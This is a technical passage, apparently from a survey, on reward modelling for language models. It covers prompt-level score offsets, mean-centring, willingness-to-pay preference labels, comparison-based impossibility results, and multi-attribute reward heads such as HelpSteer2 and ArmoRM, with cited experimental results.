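The loss allows arbitrary offsets, but real reward models may not have them. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models. They scored the responses with three reward models trained by the Bradley–Terry loss and averaged the scores for each prompt. They then fitted a linear model to predict this average from the prompt alone. Random offsets would be impossible to predict, but on prompts it had not seen, the linear model explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance for one reward model and 22 to 45 percent for the other two.

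Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. Training data usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalise best by using one scale for all prompts. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose to other responses on almost any prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

An offset can be predictable and still be wrong. If a reward model added five points to every coding prompt, its averages would be highly predictable, but a filter based on them would keep too much code. The routing system that the team built from its predictions avoids this problem because it compares language models on the same prompt, so any offset they share cancels out. It predicts each model's average score on the prompt, subtracts a penalty for computing cost, and picks the model with the highest result.

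### Training on the prompt's mean

*Poolwise*, by Mateusz Modrzejewski and Tomasz Radzikowski, tests whether learning the mean rating improves selection across prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. They compared three versions that were otherwise identical. The first used the full squared error. The second kept the mean term but gave it the wrong targets by shuffling the mean ratings among prompts. The third dropped the mean term. They trained each version five times with different random seeds.

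They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and calculated the average human rating of that set.

| Mean target in training | Rating of kept set, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B | Rating of kept set, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 0.753 | 3.30 | 0.734 |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 0.747 | 3.18 | 0.737 |
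| None | 3.23 | 0.761 | 3.20 | 0.742 |

With the larger model, correct means raised the kept set's average by 0.118 points over no means (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160), although within-prompt accuracy was slightly lower. A random selection would average 2.85 and a perfect one 3.81, so the model with correct means achieved 52 percent of the possible improvement over random selection, and the model without them 39 percent. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy, which RewardBench measures, would pick the one that is worse for filtering.

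The result of 3.23 is also well above random selection, which shows that a model can learn something about quality across prompts without mean targets. This fits the idea that networks tend to use a common scale.

Dropping the mean term might help when only the order within each prompt matters, because the network then has less to fit. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, offer related evidence from methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They found that whether the loss used score differences or treated each response separately mattered more than how the method defined the score. They attribute this to how the losses interact with prompt-specific biases.

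The mean term does not always reduce within-prompt accuracy, however. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on *HelpSteer2* pairs instead, correct means gave both the best kept set and the highest within-prompt accuracy (0.681, against 0.650 without the mean term). The kept set was also 0.18 points better than that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs, but the mean term alone improved it by 0.06 points, so most of that difference had other causes.

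### Subtracting the prompt's mean score

If offsets were mostly noise, removing them should improve a filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve extra responses with two small language models, averaged their scores, and subtracted that average from the score of each original response. This method, called mean-centring, doesn't change the order of responses within a prompt.

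Centring the scores made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. Without centring, the kept sets averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. In the worst case, centring replaced half of the kept responses. The removed responses averaged 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, which accounts for the loss of 0.33. A centred score measures how far a response is above the usual standard for its prompt, so it ranks the best of several poor answers above an ordinary answer to a prompt that models handle well.

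With centring, the three models trained on comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. The offsets that pairwise training had left unconstrained therefore contained information about quality. On a test of following checkable instructions, centring also lowered the share of kept responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. The losses were smaller on a summarisation test, and one model had none.

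However, on *HelpSteer2*, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six models' raw scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. Most of the published reward models in the study also scored responses lower when the prompt was longer, while human ratings hardly changed with prompt length. The offsets therefore mix useful information with error, and the study's attempts to separate the two by calibration brought no clear improvement.

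Thresholds also transferred poorly. A threshold that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on *HelpSteer2* for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, but a developer who applies a fixed threshold to new data cannot assume it will be equally strict.

It is also unclear whether better selection leads to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool with raw and with centred scores, and the two resulting sets shared just under half of their responses. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set, and two language-model judges found no difference between the results. But neither policy clearly beat the model it started from, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between the filters. The highest-rated set also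 may not be the best one for training, because it contains fewer responses to prompts that models answer badly, and those may be the prompts where examples would help a policy most.

### WildReward across prompts

Peng and colleagues designed WildReward, the ordinal model trained on users' reactions, to give scores that developers can compare between prompts, so that a single threshold would work for every request. They tested this on 948 responses from real conversations, each labelled as well or badly received. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response scores higher than a randomly chosen badly received one. The two responses usually come from different prompts, so a reward model that added a random offset to each prompt's scores would do poorly even if it ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly.

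WildReward clearly beat several models trained on comparisons. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its ordinal loss, which fits all labels on one scale. However, the test labels came from much the same process as WildReward's training labels, and the other models had not been trained to predict such labels.

WildReward's advantage disappears on HelpSteer, which is a more neutral test. In *Poolwise*, the responses that WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. Centring lowered this by 0.165 points, which was also typical. WildReward's scores contain useful information about differences between prompts, but apparently no more than those of ordinary reward models.

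### Good overall agreement, poor best-of-*n* selection

Developers can also make the opposite mistake by checking a scorer on all prompts together and then using it to choose among responses to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all prompts, the scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores. But choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

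Most of the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. If every response to a hard prompt gets a low score in both sets, the overall correlation rises, but this does not help with choosing among those responses. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's mean from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. It also fell for all five judges in a smaller test, though the best judge's was still 0.70.

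Coarse scores added to the problem. The judge used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67 percent of the time. On a matched set of pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

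## How strongly one response is preferred

A comparison shows which of two responses is better, but not how much the difference matters. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models that differ on three prompts. On the first, model A gives correct medical advice and model B makes a dangerous mistake. On the other two, B's answers have slightly better spelling and style. If each comparison counts equally, B wins two to one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, value the medical correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2, which makes A far better overall.

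Bradley–Terry training infers the strength of a preference from how often raters agree. If 99 percent of raters choose the safe medical advice in one pair and 99 percent choose the answer without an obvious typo in another, the best-fitting score gap is log 99, or about 4.6, for both pairs. Most pairs have only one judgment, so the reward model has to estimate even the rate of agreement from similar pairs.

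The strength of a preference makes no difference to best-of-*n* selection, which picks a response to each prompt separately. It matters when training improves some responses at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum observed this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

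### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer has consistent preferences over whole models, in the sense used in economics. The value of a model π is then a sum over prompts and responses:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change which model is best, and neither does multiplying all scores for all prompts by the same positive number. But multiplying the scores for only one prompt by ten makes that prompt count ten times as much, so a different model may be best. This change can't be detected by comparing responses to the same prompt, because their order stays the same.

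The theorem is that no algorithm using only such comparisons can find the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 responds better to a medical question, and model 2 responds better to a proofreading request. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the proofreading improvement at 1, so they prefer model 1. Another developer has these two values reversed and prefers model 2. Both developers label every pair of responses identically, so however many labels they provide, the algorithm receives the same data and returns the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

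The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a method that works for all preferences, including those of a developer who cares a hundred times more about proofreading than about medicine. A developer who already knows that medical prompts matter more can give them more weight. The theorem also doesn't show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model in practice.

### Squared error on score differences

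The proposed remedy is to ask raters for a number *w*, the value of getting the better response *y*′ instead of the worse response *y*. The reward model then learns to match its score gaps to these numbers:

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i')-r_\phi(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

Suppose the gap is currently 1.2. If *w* is 3, the loss is 3.24 and the optimiser widens the gap. If *w* is 0.2, the loss is 1 and the optimiser narrows it. The plain pairwise loss would widen the gap in both cases. Under either loss, adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing.

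Whitfill and Slocum prove that this loss leads to the most preferred available model if the data cover every pair of responses to every prompt. They assume that each *w* exactly equals the difference in value between the two responses, so the result depends on whether people can supply such numbers.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed the willingness-to-pay method from experimental economics. Labellers picked the better of two responses, then stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs. Giving an amount reportedly took about 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone.

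The amounts are informative. In a pair valued at 6.34, one response was a full answer about data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers were accurate, but one was slightly more formal and informative. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, although some of that advantage arises because only the first model was trained to minimise squared error.

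Another of their arguments is weaker. The amounts have a more peaked distribution than a logistic curve, which they treat as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model assumes logistic noise in judgments of a single pair, and doesn't predict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

Using money values also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each labeller, but a richer person may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes this difference but treats everyone's preferences as equally strong on average. Labellers sometimes valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

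The labellers said what they would pay but never paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and real payments are usually not very different. If labellers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the best model would not change, but it could change if they exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement. A harder problem is that they were pricing answers to other people's questions. A healthy student might offer little for correct advice about a drug that the person asking needs.

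The labels were also noisy. Labellers agreed about 67 percent of the time on a small set of shared examples, and only one labeller judged each training example.

### Three experiments

All three experiments compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses squared error on the stated or simulated differences. None compared reward models trained with the two losses.

In the first, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Each method used the labels for individual prompts to set each model's weight. The squared-error version gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3 percent.

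The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, the squared-error version had a reported success rate of 91.7 percent and DPO 33.3 percent. The rates add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct when the labeller likes both models equally, so the squared-error version alone was right in 32 cases, DPO alone in 4, and 12 were ties. This is good evidence that the amounts help. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which probably inflates the difference. The result also shows that comparisons alone usually identified the right model.

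The second experiment used scores from an existing reward model as the true values, which gave more precise preference strengths than real labellers can supply. A policy with 7 billion parameters gained 50 percent more reward when trained with the squared-error version than with DPO, and it was better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO policy was after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that exact strengths would be worth having even with a tenth as much data, although these step counts support a seventh.

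The third experiment used the human data. On Arena-Hard, the squared-error policy won 5.9 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the DPO policy won 3.8 percent. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so the difference is about ten wins, which could easily be due to chance.

On new pairs of responses, the two policies' implied scores matched the labellers' choices 51.6 and 51.1 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 percent, which suggests that the squared-error version concentrated on the pairs that labellers valued most. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. The results also depended heavily on the penalty strength β. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the unweighted figures to 65.0 and 50.0 percent, while raising it to 0.25 gave 34.0 percent for both.

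### How much comparisons can cost

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) estimates how bad the worst case can be. It treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies learned before post-training, and post-training as choosing which strategy to use for which prompts. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. The following example has the same structure as the paper's and uses three prompts that the model can't tell apart.

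| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The careful strategy has the highest total value, but the direct strategy wins the most comparisons, and Bradley–Terry training favours the direct one. Zhao and colleagues prove that every comparison-based method can fail this way, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. With *m* strategies, the best available policy can be better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √*m*. This can happen even when all raters agree.

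Zhao and colleagues suggest that the careful strategy resembles backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It usually chose the one without. The test left out questions where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer, and raters would presumably reward it there. The test therefore shows that comparisons can penalise caution when it turns out to be unnecessary, but not that the penalty outweighs the benefit overall.

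### Whether disagreement reveals strength

These theorems assume that raters always choose the more valuable response. Real raters sometimes make mistakes, which can provide information about how much more valuable one response is than another. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and the noise is the same for every prompt, repeated comparisons recover these differences in value.

The trouble is the assumption of equal noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the amount of noise *q*(*x*) vary between prompts:

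$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If the gap in quality between two responses is 6 and the noise in raters' judgments is 2, the probability that a rater prefers the better response is σ(3), or 95 percent. A gap of 0.6 with noise of 0.2 gives the same probability, so comparisons reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise. This can be a problem when raters miss serious errors. Almost everyone notices a typo, but many raters may miss a wrong drug dose. The reward model could then learn a smaller gap for the dose than for the typo, even though the dose matters much more.

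Zhao and colleagues find a similar problem when a response's chance of winning is its share of the two responses' total value, as in Bradley and Terry's original formula. A response worth 30 then has the same chance against one worth 10 as a response worth 3 has against one worth 1. In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to *m* itself.

Khorasani and colleagues use labels such as "slightly better" to estimate a noise level from features of the prompt. Most prompts have only one pair of responses, which is never enough to determine that prompt's noise, so they pool data across prompts. With a reward model as the judge, their best policy beat DPO in 65 to 68 percent of comparisons on prompts from HelpSteer3, a newer NVIDIA dataset. That policy also corrected for response length, so it is unclear how much the noise estimate contributed.

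A developer may not need to ask how strongly raters prefer one response for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that limits the worst-case loss to a constant factor if the number of questions about strength grows with the square of log *m*. Raters could answer these questions by flagging especially bad responses or saying how much better one response is.

### The case for plain comparisons

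In their 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, supports this. Some raters gave the highest or lowest score 10 percent of the time, while others did so 81 percent of the time. Raters agreed more closely when they compared pairs.

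Comparisons can also be easier to fit. Christiano and colleagues replaced them with the true reward for each video clip and trained the reward model by squared error. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games. The true rewards contained no human error, so noisy raters cannot explain the advantage of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the large variation in the size of the rewards.

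Willingness to pay could cause the same problem. If all scores start equal, a pair valued at 100 has 250,000 times the squared error of a pair valued at 0.2, so one mistaken amount can outweigh thousands of ordinary labels.

The main objection to scores applies less to asking how strongly a labeller prefers one response. A labeller who sees both responses and chooses one before saying how much better it is still provides a comparison, and a developer can ignore the amount if it proves unreliable. Christiano and colleagues' model also gives a reason to collect more than choices. It assumes that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the better response never has more than a 95 percent chance of being chosen. Once the gap in quality is large enough to bring the chance near that limit, a larger gap hardly changes the choices.

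### Graded preferences

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are simpler than money. Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that recording only which response is preferred discards ties and other fine distinctions.

Strong preferences may be more stable than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9 percent) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

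Reward models can learn these grades to some extent. The ordinal model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* predicted the exact grade for 29.7 percent of 448 test pairs and came within one level for 72.5 percent. Shifting every training label by one level barely changed its RewardBench score. The learned thresholds may have adjusted to offset the shift, but RewardBench can't confirm that the predicted strengths were right because it tests only which response scores higher.

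### Agreement and response time

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of preference strength to rank a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest, without treating the signals as exact measurements. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. The training applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the gaps, with an extra item fixed at zero and ranked last to push the preferred response's score above the other's. If two gaps are 1.7 and 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.42 to ranking the larger gap first and 0.17 to the reverse order, with the zero item last in both.

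Three signals of preference strength were tested on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Training on agreement among the four raised the score on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 points over plain Bradley–Terry training. It also matched the plain model's score with about 30 percent fewer pairs, although measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.414). Response time did not help, perhaps because the recorded time included filling in other labels.

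In theory, response time should help measure how strongly a rater prefers one response. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes it as essentially free to collect and proposes a loss that combines it with choices. A common model, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses, treats a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the score gap. The rater decides when the walk reaches either of two boundaries. With the boundaries used in the 2026 paper, choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Raising the gap from 5 to 10 increases the probability of choosing the better response only from 99.3 to 99.995 percent, but it halves the average decision time. Response time can therefore distinguish between large gaps that lead to nearly identical choices.

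How quickly raters choose and how often they agree measure how clear a preference is, but not how much it matters. A rater can spot a typo in a second but may need minutes to check a drug dose, even though an error in the dose matters more. *RewardBench 2* does not test for this difference, because it does not weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

Raters could answer that question without money or a numerical scale by saying which of two improvements matters more. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would give opposite answers, so the theorem does not rule out this kind of comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of score gaps determines the scores up to a linear transformation. However, a rater has to read two prompts and four responses to make a single choice.

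## Several qualities combined into one score

Raters can often judge separate qualities of a response as well as how good it is overall. A response may be correct but hard to follow, or helpful but too long. A reward model can predict a score for each quality, but the training algorithm needs one number, so developers have to decide how much each quality counts.

### Attribute heads and their weights

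Of the five outputs of the *HelpSteer2* reward models that Wang and colleagues trained, helpfulness, correctness and coherence measure quality, while complexity and verbosity describe style. A complexity of 0 means language a child could follow, and 4 means the language of an expert. A verbosity of 0 means as short as possible, and 4 means unusually long. The team multiplied each output *r<sub>k</sub>* by a weight *a<sub>k</sub>* and added the results:

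$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}a_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Standard deviation of ratings | Correlation with helpfulness | Rater agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
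| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

(The published list gives the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", presumably a misprint for 0.3.)

An example from the annotation guidelines shows how the weights work. A user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, in the order of the table. A full sentence with the same content has 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. With the 70B model's weights, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. Compared with "No", the full sentence loses 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity, and gains 0.55 for complexity.

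Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on choices between responses can learn to score length as if it were quality, because longer responses tend to be more helpful. A separate verbosity output lets the network distinguish length from quality, and the negative weight on that output in the combined score corrects for any amount by which length still raises the other outputs.

The team searched for the best weights. To train policies, it used only the first three attributes, weighted 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45, because this combination best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench. RewardBench is therefore no longer an independent test of these weights.

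The weights are also weak evidence of what raters value. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are so closely correlated that moving 0.1 of weight from one to the other typically changes a response's score by about 0.04, while the combined contribution of the two attributes has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Very different splits between them therefore produce nearly the same ranking.

Weights can also be fitted to comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. One answer in each pair drew on personal information from earlier conversations. A language model read some of the labelled pairs and proposed features that might explain the choices, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. In one run this produced twelve features. Logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted which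 answer people chose. This amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant for any general preference for personalised answers.

The fitted model correctly predicted 72.8 percent of 291 clear preferences, always for people whose judgments it had not been trained on. A language model asked to judge directly got 59.6 percent right, and existing reward models averaged 58.8 percent. The other models had not been trained on any judgments of this kind, which probably explains part of the difference.

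However developers choose the weights, a fixed weighted sum of linear heads is itself a linear head:

$$\sum_k a_k\,(w_k^\top h+b_k)=\Big(\sum_k a_k w_k\Big)^{\!\top} h+\sum_k a_k b_k$$

A single output could therefore compute the same score. Separate attributes can still help because training on them may improve the network's vector *h*, and because developers can change the weights later.

### ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights

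Correctness matters more in an answer about drug doses than in a joke. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that adjusts its weights to the prompt. It has 19 attribute outputs and a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt and produces a weight *g<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) for each output:

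$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19}g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

Suppose there are only two attributes, correctness and humour. Response A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for humour, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the gating network gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and humour 0.2, A wins by 0.76 to 0.56. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 0.71 to 0.41.

The developers started from a network already trained on comparisons and froze it. They then fitted the 19 outputs to ratings by linear regression, a computation small enough for an ordinary processor. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, they trained the gating network last, with the Bradley–Terry loss and everything else frozen. If Δ is the score gap between the chosen response *y<sup>c</sup>* and the rejected response *y<sup>r</sup>*, then, leaving out a scaling factor,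 the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_k}=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(r_k(x,y^c)-r_k(x,y^r)\big)$$

The loss therefore raises the weights of attributes on which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. From many such pairs, the gating network learns which attributes raters favor for each kind of prompt.

ArmoRM scored 90.8 on RewardBench, between the *HelpSteer2* models with 70 billion parameters (88.8) and 340 billion parameters (92.0). But Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that ArmoRM also had far more training data: about 585,000 examples for its attribute outputs and about a million for its gating network, compared with about 20,000 rated responses in *HelpSteer2*. The scores therefore don't show how much the gating network contributed.

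Combining attributes in this way can also change the size of the score gaps. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, measured average gaps between paired responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a Skywork model with a single output. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the higher-scoring response's probability relative to the other by 1.6, while a gap of 5 multiplies it by more than 10²¹. A developer who swaps one model for the other has to rescale the scores or change β.

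### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose a user asks a risky question and the policy can give three responses, valued here for helpfulness and safety.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | *a* | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | *b* | 0 |
| Safe partial advice | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45(*a* + *b*) | 0.45 |

Many people would prefer the partial advice, but no non-negative weights *a* and *b* score it above both other responses. Since *a* + *b* is at most twice the larger weight, the advice scores at most 0.9 times that weight, while one of the other two always scores the full weight. (If both weights are zero, all three tie.) A gating network does not help, because it applies the same weights to every response to a given prompt.

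On a graph of helpfulness against safety, the partial advice lies below the straight line between the other two responses. A balanced response at (0.55, 0.55) would lie above that line and would get the highest combined score whenever helpfulness had between 45 and 55 percent of the total weight.

A policy that gives full instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both qualities, compared with 0.45 for the partial advice. Rejecting the partial advice based on the weighted sum is therefore right if only the averages matter. It is wrong if each user should get an acceptable answer, because every response from the mixed policy fails completely on one quality.

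The KL penalty reduces the problem. With both weights at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a policy whose reference model assigns equal probability to all three responses would give the partial advice 23 percent of the time. With β at 0.01, the figure falls to 0.3 percent.

The problem comes from adding the attributes, which lets a high value on one make up for zero on another. A nonlinear score solves it while still giving each response a single number. Taking the smaller of the two values, as in the last column, or multiplying them makes the partial advice score clearly highest.

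### The "reward is enough" debate

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about a broader version of this question. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and learning, can be understood as serving to maximise a scalar reward, meaning a single number at each step. They argued that one number can represent many kinds of goals, including attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases.

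In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Peter Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward can drive intelligent behaviour but dispute that a single number is sufficient. They object that a weighted sum misses some good compromises, such as the partial advice above, and that someone has to fix the trade-off before training starts. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt when priorities change, while an agent trained on one combined reward may have to learn again. They also consider it dangerous to build very capable systems that maximise a single number, because such systems give no weight to anything the number leaves out.

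The first objection applies only to weighted sums. If developers know the trade-off they want, and it is consistent enough to fit on one scale, they can write it as a nonlinear score. The objection about changing priorities is harder to answer. Developers often don't know the right trade-off in advance, and different users may want different ones. Keeping attributes separate makes the score easy to change, and best-of-*n* selection can use the new score immediately, but a policy trained on the old score has to be retrained.

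SteerLM, a method that Wang and colleagues used in *HelpSteer2*, avoids some of that retraining. The policy receives target values for the attributes along with the prompt, and learns to write responses that match them. The team set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4, and complexity and verbosity to 2. If *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response has the target attributes *a*, and π<sub>0</sub> is a model trained without targets, the policy that SteerLM 2.0 aims for is

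$$\pi^*(y\mid x,a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)$$

This is the same as the best policy under a KL penalty when β is 1 and the reward is log *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*). For any one set of targets, SteerLM therefore still maximises a single score. But that score is nonlinear, so it can favour a response of medium length over both a shorter and a longer one, whereas a weight on verbosity always favours either longer or shorter responses. The same policy can also be used for other targets without retraining.

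In the team's tests, this flexibility made little difference to performance. The second round of SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of two-part questions graded by GPT-4-Turbo, while PPO trained on the weighted sum of three attributes scored 8.13. On Arena Hard, PPO led by 39.9 to 39.1, well within the margin of error.

### Whether training on attributes helps

The simplest alternative to choosing weights is to ask raters for an overall judgment. The *HelpSteer2* guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, so raters weighed correctness, clarity and length themselves. They could do so nonlinearly, for instance by giving a low rating to any answer with a serious mistake, however clear it was.

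In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the one trained on all five attributes (93.0 against 92.4). The difference is too small to show that the extra attributes do harm, but these results give no sign that they improved the overall score. Wang and colleagues note that a single output also removes the risk of conflict between the five objectives and the need to choose weights for them.

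Zhang and colleagues did find a benefit from attributes when they used them alongside comparisons. They put two heads on one network, with output *r* for the overall score and a list of outputs **r**<sub>M</sub> for the attributes, and trained both at once:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^c)-r(x,y^r)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{r}_M(x,y)-\mathbf{s}\rVert^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual pairwise loss, and the second is the squared error against the attribute ratings **s**. The two terms can use different prompts and responses, so developers can combine a large set of comparisons with a small set of ratings. After training, developers can use the overall head alone.

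The next table shows how often each reward model picked the better response. All the models were built on a language model with 2 billion parameters and learned from 400,000 comparisons in the Unified-Feedback collection. The joint model also learned from the *HelpSteer2* ratings. GRM is a rival method that trains the network to keep generating text while it learns to score.

| Test | Comparisons only | Three models combined | GRM | Joint training |
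|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | 73.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| MT-Bench comparisons (unfamiliar) | 71.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.4 |

Joint training added 9.8 points on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only 2.2 points on MT-Bench, where combining three ordinary models did slightly better. With 40,000 comparisons, the gains were 7.1 points on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues also used PPO to train policies on both kinds of reward model. GPT-4o chose the responses of policies trained on the joint reward model in 71 to 76 percent of comparisons.

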